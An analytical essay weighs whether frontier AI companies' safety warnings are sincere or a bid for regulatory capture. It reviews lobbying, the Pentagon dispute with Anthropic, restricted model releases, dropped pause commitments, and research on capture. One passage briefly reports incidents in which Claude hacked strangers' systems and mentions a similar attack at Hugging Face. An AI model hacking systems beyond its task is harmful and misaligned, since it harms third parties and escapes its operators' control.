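Most heads of large technology companies behave as if warning about AI were bad for business. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Huang told *The New Yorker* that AI is only processing data, though Nvidia has profited from the boom about as much as any company. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical".

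Mark Zuckerberg had a commercial reason to dislike warnings about AI, since he evidently expected them to lead to unwelcome rules. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Alexander's third argument is that a plot based on alarm would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells lawmakers its product might kill everyone can't choose how they respond. They might give it a licence that its rivals can't afford, but they might also make it pay for damage or shut it down, as Yudkowsky and Soares would like. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who shares a blog with Cowen, discussed the charge in a September 2026 post called "What regulatory capture actually looks like". Cowen agrees with him that the standard model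 of capture does not apply here, because he thinks the leaders care much more about beating one another than about winning over the regulator.

One weakness of this comparison is that Microsoft and Amazon sell many other things and already have their customers' trust, whereas Anthropic began as a small company that needed to stand out. Amodei says that being known for responsible practices helps Anthropic. In his November essay, he wrote that many recruits joined because of one of these practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He added that customers sometimes respond the same way. He thinks this is good because it pushes rivals to copy the practice.

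A reputation for taking danger seriously is therefore worth money to Anthropic, by its chief executive's account. But benefiting from that reputation is different from frightening people into buying. According to Karpf, Anthropic pitched investors before its share sale on a potential market of $30 trillion, which depends on AI being useful and on people surviving.

The distraction theory has done worse in tests. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured public opinion, so they can't rule out that hearings on extinction leave lawmakers less time for hearings on plagiarism. But nobody has produced a document in which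 a frontier lab's leader says he hopes for this.

### What the companies did about particular bills

If the companies wanted rules that shut out small rivals, we would expect them to have supported bills that would impose costly duties. Their record on such bills is mixed, and Anthropic and OpenAI often took different sides.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
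| Proposed ban on state AI laws (Congress, 2025) | Opposed it | Asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Wanted companies that met federal or European standards to count as compliant |

SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI said that safety rules of this kind should come from the federal government, which is a respectable position. Altman had asked for such rules in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. But two years later, when a senator asked him about a European-style system of approval before release, he said such a system would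 be "disastrous".

SB 53, which Newsom signed, requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Sacks made his accusation five weeks after Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Amodei pointed to this threshold in his reply. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. Because of the threshold, most of Sacks's charge does not hold for this law. In the earlier example, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would be exempt from the heaviest duties, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to meet them.

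Amodei has since said that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous for the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic made sacrifices in this and several other choices, though he thinks circumstances forced some of those choices.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, and that leaked in October 2026, looks worse for the company. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

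*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's response from Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government. He said that policymakers had asked to see Anthropic's existing ideas as a bill, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. In his November essay, he wrote that a federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

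The leaked draft is good evidence that Anthropic bargains over rules as other companies do, but weak evidence that it planned to crush small rivals, because the draft would have overridden the same state laws for them too.

Political donations show the same division among the companies. Brockman and his wife helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, including money from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants a single national framework in place of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Brockman, who gave as an individual, has said that he sees his political giving as part of the mission of making AI benefit humanity. Meta set up its own political groups to support candidates friendly to the industry.

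Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Sacks might call that an attempt to buy the rules Anthropic likes, but a joint plot by the leading labs is very unlikely, because people at Anthropic and OpenAI have funded opposite sides of the same argument.

### Sincere alarm, used selectively

A leader who has long and sincerely feared AI can still use that fear when it suits him. He can stress the danger when he asks for limits on competitors and play it down when someone asks about his own product.

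Anthropic has shown signs of this. After incidents in which Claude hacked strangers' systems, the company wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that this too could have gone better. In his September essay, by contrast, he warned readers not to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, though he also mentioned that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

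Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) describes another example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He writes that the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei that September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead talked about whether Coxon's concerns were mainly about Anthropic, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". This is a hostile account of a few minutes of television. If it is fair, Amodei was evasive, but he also passed up free advertising, so the episode is evidence against Trent's theory, though it supports the charge of selective alarm.

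The stronger models that rahulxyz complained about, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, came out soon after the essay, and spending on computing power kept growing. Amodei can answer that he never promised to stop releasing models and wrote that progress would "still seem fast". That reading makes his conduct consistent with the essay, but it also makes the essay less demanding.

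Cynics pay less attention to the policy that most clearly handicaps competitors, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei wants to keep them and supports three bills on the subject. Chinese labs compete with Anthropic and need those chips. He may well support the restrictions on principle, since he has argued for years that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, and Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. But the restrictions would protect Anthropic's market even if his reasoning about China were wrong.

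Whether pacing would do the same depends on details that nobody has settled. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability, a rival's scores 94, and each normally gains a point a month, so the rival is six months behind. If a rule halves everybody's speed for a year, Anthropic reaches 106 instead of 112 and the rival reaches 100, which preserves Anthropic's six-point lead. If a rule instead forbids anyone to go above 100 for six months, the rival catches up completely, although this rule delays the most advanced model by the same six months.

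Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel would want the same thing, so the cartel accusation can't be settled until there is an agreement to examine. If he asked for a cap that let Anthropic's rivals catch up, it would be much harder to believe he was protecting the company's position.

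## What they did when money and stated principle conflicted

Leaders of frontier labs rarely have to choose between money and principle, because much of what they do for safety also helps the business. Safety research attracts staff, and companies prefer to buy a model that behaves well. These actions reveal little about their motives, just as a mechanic on commission would replace a badly worn brake pad whether she was honest or greedy. Her customers learn something about her only when she turns down a sale she could have made.

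Since early 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each faced decisions in which a stated principle conflicted with their financial interests. Anyone judging those decisions should look at the cost the leader could foresee at the time, since a refusal that looked ruinous may turn out to cost little.

### The Pentagon's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic, whose terms already allowed offensive cyber operations, gave up most of its restrictions. But it would not let the military use Claude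 for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. It would also cut the company off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

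The $200 million contract was small, about one day's revenue for Anthropic at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. The blacklisting was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told the court that the blacklisting could lower its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic gave these figures as a litigant trying to prove harm. But Hegseth had spelled out the penalty before Amodei answered, so Amodei knew he was risking far more than one contract.

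Officials accused him of seeking publicity. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic was using the talks for its own public relations, and Hegseth called its stance "corporate virtue-signaling". The refusal did bring rewards. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which may have helped it recruit. But publicity seems an unlikely motive, because nobody could have counted on a few weeks of admiration to make up for a penalty the government had never before imposed on an American company in this way.

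It is more plausible that Amodei expected the Pentagon to give way. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Making both threats at once suggested that he might be bluffing. This could explain the refusal on 26 February, but it explains less well why Anthropic kept both limits after Hegseth carried out the other threat. By then, though, the company would have lost much of the admiration it had just won if it had retreated.

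Hegseth alleged a third motive, that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations, which would fit Cowen's view that the leaders mainly want power. Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. But Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut it down once it was installed. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have made little sense if he wanted control over the military.

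The private emails between Amodei and Michael count in Amodei's favour. For nearly three months before the dispute came to a head, he gave the reasons that he later gave the public. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. (He had no objection to autonomous weapons in principle, so he was defending a narrower position than some of his admirers supposed.)

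Hegseth told him that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement contained the same two limits in another form, but Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater". Altman later admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance. People still dispute whether OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, but OpenAI did gain a customer that Anthropic lost.

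### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures within weeks. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, that they were "very close" to a contract.

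Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement issued the next day, he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

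The federal appeals court in Washington was more receptive to that argument. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the other law, calling Anthropic's exposure a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might justify the label. Those two ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September and rejected the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" mid-operation, and reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

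The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, one designation stands. Lin has struck down the other and blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

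Both courts were judging the government's conduct, so neither ruling settles why Amodei refused.

### Keeping a model off the market

On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. It said the model was so good at hacking that only selected organisations should have it, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and promised participants up to $100 million of free use.

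Nobody has published an estimate of the sales Anthropic gave up. On 9 June it made a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, available to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore cost it about two months of general sales.

The danger was real. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its advantage in finding them was unclear. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access. A company short of computing power may prefer to offer an expensive model to a few customers first. The participants also included Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, whose business any AI company would want.

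The restriction also helped Anthropic with the government that had just blacklisted it. According to Lin's order, the company briefed senior officials before anyone outside it had the model, and ten days after the announcement Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks with White House officials. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos. Lin then cited this cooperation as a reason to doubt that the government saw Anthropic as a saboteur, so a decision Anthropic made in the name of safety also helped it in court.

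A leader who cared only about profit might have done the same for two months. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of principle than the Pentagon refusal, where the costs were larger and the benefits harder to foresee.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced it on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, and dropped that commitment. There is no evidence that the two events were connected. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, points to another coincidence, that Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month at a valuation of $380 billion.

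Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing an automatic trigger with more flexible responses. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". *TIME* also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

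*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, another newsletter essay, argues that the promise to pause was the only commitment that really bound the company. Anthropic never had to pause while the promise was in force, so it withdrew the promise without finding out what keeping it would cost.

Anthropic's reasons may still be honest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives one of them, which is that a pause would let less responsible developers take the lead and leave Anthropic unable to do safety research. Another is that the old policy gave the company an incentive to avoid admitting that a model was dangerous. An employee judging whether ambiguous test results crossed the policy's danger threshold would know that a "yes" could stop work while about $18 billion in bills came due every three months. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts that the employee would lean towards "no".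 If a "yes" no longer stops work, the employee can report the danger more candidly.

The trouble with this argument is that it counts against every safety rule that is expensive to obey. Anthropic could have dealt with the bias directly by keeping the pause and letting outsiders decide when a model had reached the threshold for it.

The argument about competitors has a different weakness, since Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Its original policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules. Several companies published safety frameworks, but no government required a pause. That is a legitimate reason to reconsider, but a race among well-funded labs was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause was most likely to matter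 during such a race.

Anthropic has since looked to industry-wide restraint. In June, Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that the company thought the world would benefit from having the option to slow down. By then investors valued it at $965 billion, and it had confidentially submitted a draft of its share filing. In the public version that October, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators but treated other measures to pace AI development as something the whole industry must do. He also thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

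Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a filing, so it is probably a better guide to Anthropic's plans than an interview. The filing gives investors little reason to expect Anthropic to pause alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### Google's ban on weapons work

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, under which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required government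 certifications. The pledge cost Google some business, but it also calmed employees the company could not easily replace.

Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote in a blog post that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI development. Five months later the Pentagon gave Google an AI agreement worth up to $200 million, on the same day it gave one to Anthropic. Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was about $350 billion, so the agreement was worth at most about five hours of revenue. If money explains the change, the attraction must have been the wider market for military computing.

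A person who supported the ban in 2018 could have sincerely changed his mind by 2025. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and other AI companies were already working with the armed forces. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. Google's explanation, that democracies need to lead in AI, is a reason to help them defend themselves, but it doesn't explain why Google also dropped its promise about surveillance that breaks international norms. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which leaves much more to Google's own judgement.

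The reversal is particularly awkward for Hassabis. *TIME* reported that when DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that Google would never use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Hassabis signed the post defending the reversal, but he did not control Google and may not have made the decision himself.

### OpenAI's limit on profit

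When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns to prevent a few shareholders from keeping most of the wealth if it built AGI. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it restructured and gave investors ordinary shares.

The public gave up the most in the outcome the profit cap was designed for, in which OpenAI becomes extremely successful. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, investors and staff could take all of it under the old rules, while the nonprofit's present 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules but would now receive $2.6 trillion. In this example, the new arrangement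 is worse for the nonprofit once total payouts pass about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit also holds a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover some of the difference.

Altman said in May 2025 that the cap on investors' profits had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did in a world with many good AGI companies. That may be true, but it is a better reason to think the cap harmless than to remove it. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors will never reach the cap. They would insist on removing it only if they thought they might reach it, or if the complicated structure put off other buyers.

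The need for money explains the timing better, because SoftBank had set a deadline for a restructuring. Altman held no direct stake that could have gained value from the change, so it is more consistent with investor pressure than with personal greed. But OpenAI knew it would need outside capital when it made the original promise, because it set up the for-profit arm to raise that capital.

### Employees who put their own money at risk

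A chief executive who turns down a contract mostly risks other people's money. If the blacklisting had cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, each founder would have lost about $370 million on paper, based on *Forbes*'s estimate of their wealth that January. The founders had already promised four-fifths of their wealth to charity. Some employees have risked a far larger share of what they had.

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a promise never to criticise it. If he refused, he could lose shares he had already earned, worth about $2 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's wealth. He refused. The news site Vox revealed the terms in May. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with similar provisions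 that carried Altman's signature. OpenAI released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. He could not have counted on that when he refused, so his choice is strong evidence that he cared more about being free to speak than about the money.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after only four months, and two months before any of his shares would have vested. (The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions three years at the lab, which probably includes his time at OpenAI.) Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, did not report what the shares were worth, but Anthropic was weeks from filing to sell its stock when Coxon left. He told Mills that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

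He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had not given up every financial interest in AI. He may also have wanted attention, and about 100 million people saw his posts. But if he had waited two months, he could have had both a large audience and the shares he gave up. His early departure suggests that he either felt real urgency or thought people would believe him more if he left without them. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He feared it would do so under pressure, so his resignation is evidence of how worried he was, not of misconduct by Amodei.

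Employees who stay at a lab may be as worried as those who resign. After Coxon's resignation, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, had said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. If a lab has 1,000 employees, half of them deeply worried, and 2% of the worried ones resign in a year, ten people leave and 490 of the 990 who remain are still worried.

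Some employees who stay may think they can do more good inside, as Amodei says of Anthropic's place in the race. Others may need the salary or want their shares to vest. Many probably have both kinds of reason and don't know which they would put first if they had to choose. Coxon and Kokotajlo did have to choose, but we can't infer from their choices what their former colleagues would have done.

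| Case | Money at stake | What happened | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon terms, February 2026 | $200 million contract, and perhaps billions in other sales | Amodei refused to allow two uses | He expected the Pentagon to give way |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About two months of general sales, value unknown | Anthropic limited access | Scarce computing power, and goodwill from officials and large customers |
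| Promise to pause, February 2026 | About $18 billion in bills during a three-month pause | Anthropic dropped the promise | Honest belief that pausing alone would help less careful rivals |
| Weapons pledge, February 2025 | Access to military contracts | Google deleted it | Honest change of mind after the war in Ukraine |
| Profit cap, October 2025 | Up to $20 billion from SoftBank | OpenAI removed it | Honest belief that competition had made it unnecessary |
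| Kokotajlo, April 2024 | About $2 million | He refused to promise silence | He expected a reputation for independence to help his later work |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Unvested shares, value not public | He resigned and spoke out | He wanted attention |

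## How researchers study industry influence and capture

Political scientists and economists have studied industry influence for decades by comparing many firms, officials, laws or research papers and checking whether the results favour whoever has money at stake. They do this without trying to work out any executive's private motives. They call it regulatory capture when an industry's actions turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

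### From Stigler to a stricter test

In a 1971 article, the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* quotes his claim that an industry acquires regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese add that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate it with him.

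The theory depends on which party has the most at stake per member. Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and brings five established firms $20 million each. Few customers would write a letter to save a dollar, but each firm could spend millions on lobbying to keep the rule and still profit. Stigler's own examples were occupational licensing and state limits on truck weights.

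In a 2006 review of the research, Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished two meanings of capture. In the narrow one, regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that oversee them. The broad one, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites, covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Under the broad meaning, Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 would count as capture, and so would a charity's campaign for the same bill, whether or not the law did any good. *Law Proofing the Future* also gives reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

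Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that scholars had become too quick to diagnose capture. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though later writers often cited it as proof that the railways had captured the commission.

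Stigler encouraged a similar shortcut by telling researchers to infer a law's true purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. For the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after him, ran an essay that put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

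Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for somebody to prove it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. intentional action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that a company had a motive or benefited is not enough to meet this standard. The researchers quote a character in a P. D. James novel who says, "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." The standard is hard to meet. The closest American case they know of is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted entry to the airline business until the government abolished the board, and even there they think the airlines' role is hard to prove.

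They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or replaced it completely. Under *weak capture*, the rule still helps the public, but less than it would have without the industry's influence. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that the old view that big firms always buy rules to keep out competitors is increasingly hard to reconcile with the evidence. Much of the capture alleged in recent decades is what they call *corrosive*, meaning that an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. Critics who call the labs' safety warnings a bid for capture usually mean the older kind, which keeps out competitors.

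### Kwak's cultural capture

Officials can come to favour an industry without a bribe, a threat or the hope of a job in it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak examined American bank regulation before the 2008 crash. According to ProMarket, he argued that the financial sector won regulators over partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public. He identified three ways social ties make officials easier to convince.

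Identity, status and relationships can all make regulators more receptive to industry's views. Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as belonging to their own group, so an official who trained as a programmer may trust a lab's engineers more readily than a consumer advocate. Officials also tend to defer to people they consider richer, cleverer or more distinguished than themselves. An official who sees the same executives at dinners and conferences may find it awkward to rule against them.

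Unlike the survey of flattered chief executives, Kwak's theory concerns the judgement of officials rather than that of the leaders themselves. A famous founder could affect a minister's judgement without intending to, just because the minister is pleased to know them.

Cultural capture is difficult to prove. An official who agrees with Demis Hassabis about AI may be deferring to him because he is a Nobel laureate or may have heard a good argument, and the resulting policy would look the same. To tell which, a researcher would need to know whether the official would have accepted the same argument from somebody unknown. Carpenter and Moss take the idea of cultural capture seriously but apply their usual standard, counting a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about. This excludes cases in which a leader's fame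 swayed officials without any deliberate effort by firms.

### The test applied to Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies lobbied hard over these duties, so the duties are a good case for trying out Carpenter and Moss's test.

The test starts with the public interest. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggested one practical measure of it: the purpose lawmakers wrote into a statute. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI Act's purpose, which is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI while ensuring "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights". This is specific enough to argue about, but it contains two aims, so a lobbyist can defend lighter duties by saying they would help more people use AI.

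The final EU AI Act is stricter on general-purpose models than the European Commission's first proposal but narrower than the European Parliament's version, so whether policy shifted depends on the starting point. The Commission's proposal, in April 2021, contained no specific duties for these models. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to require developers of all such models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. The final Act requires this kind of risk assessment only for models that pose a "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Other developers mainly have to document their models, summarise their training data and respect copyright. The Parliament's text was also an opening position in a negotiation, so some of it was likely to be dropped.

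There is plenty of evidence that AI companies have tried to influence policy. *TIME* obtained a paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022, in which the company argued that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments. Policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described industry attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Another said that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

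It is harder to show that this lobbying caused the narrower law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Companies may have persuaded them, but governments that hope for a national champion have their own reasons to regulate it lightly. The three countries also failed to get their main demand, because the final Act kept binding duties. To settle the question, a researcher would need drafts and correspondence showing that officials changed a particular clause because a company asked them to.

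The evidence therefore supports weak, corrosive capture at most, and only if the Parliament's version is a fair measure of what the public should have got. It doesn't support strong capture, which would mean Europeans were worse off with these duties than with none. Critics also object to the later code of practice, which explains how developers can comply. According to an account cited by Birhane and colleagues, successive drafts of the code became weaker until protections for human rights were optional.

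### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues interviewed American and European policy experts in January and February 2024 to find out how companies try to influence American AI policy. They held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. For each channel of influence, they counted the interviews in which experts identified it as important.

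| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers whom officials listen to | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or sharing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for expertise or fame | 7 |
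| Media capture | Influencing journalists or paying for coverage | 7 |

By contrast, only four experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time. These counts show what well-placed people worried about, not how often companies used each method or whether it worked.

The interviews give some support to Kwak's theory. One expert said that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO" and may echo his views for that reason. Another described executives who dismissed outside critics as out of date and claimed that only people who build AI understand it. But no one said that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought bank regulators had with finance.

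Most of the experts did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and competitiveness. People with such different views of the public interest will often disagree about whether a given law serves it.

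The interviews took place before the fight over California's SB 1047 and before Brockman and others put money into political campaigns, so the experts might rank donations higher today. Wei and colleagues also chose their interviewees partly through people they knew, so a different group of 17 might have stressed other channels.

### How Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances

Birhane and colleagues wanted a fuller list of the methods companies use to gain influence. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation, and they also read earlier research on tobacco, oil and drug companies. They identified 27 mechanisms in five categories. These include lobbying, bribery, political donations and the "revolving door" between government and industry, as well as looser items such as hyping technology, playing the victim and governments adopting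 the industry's framing.

The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, which came from two sources:

- They drew 25 at random from 100 articles that members of the group had already collected.
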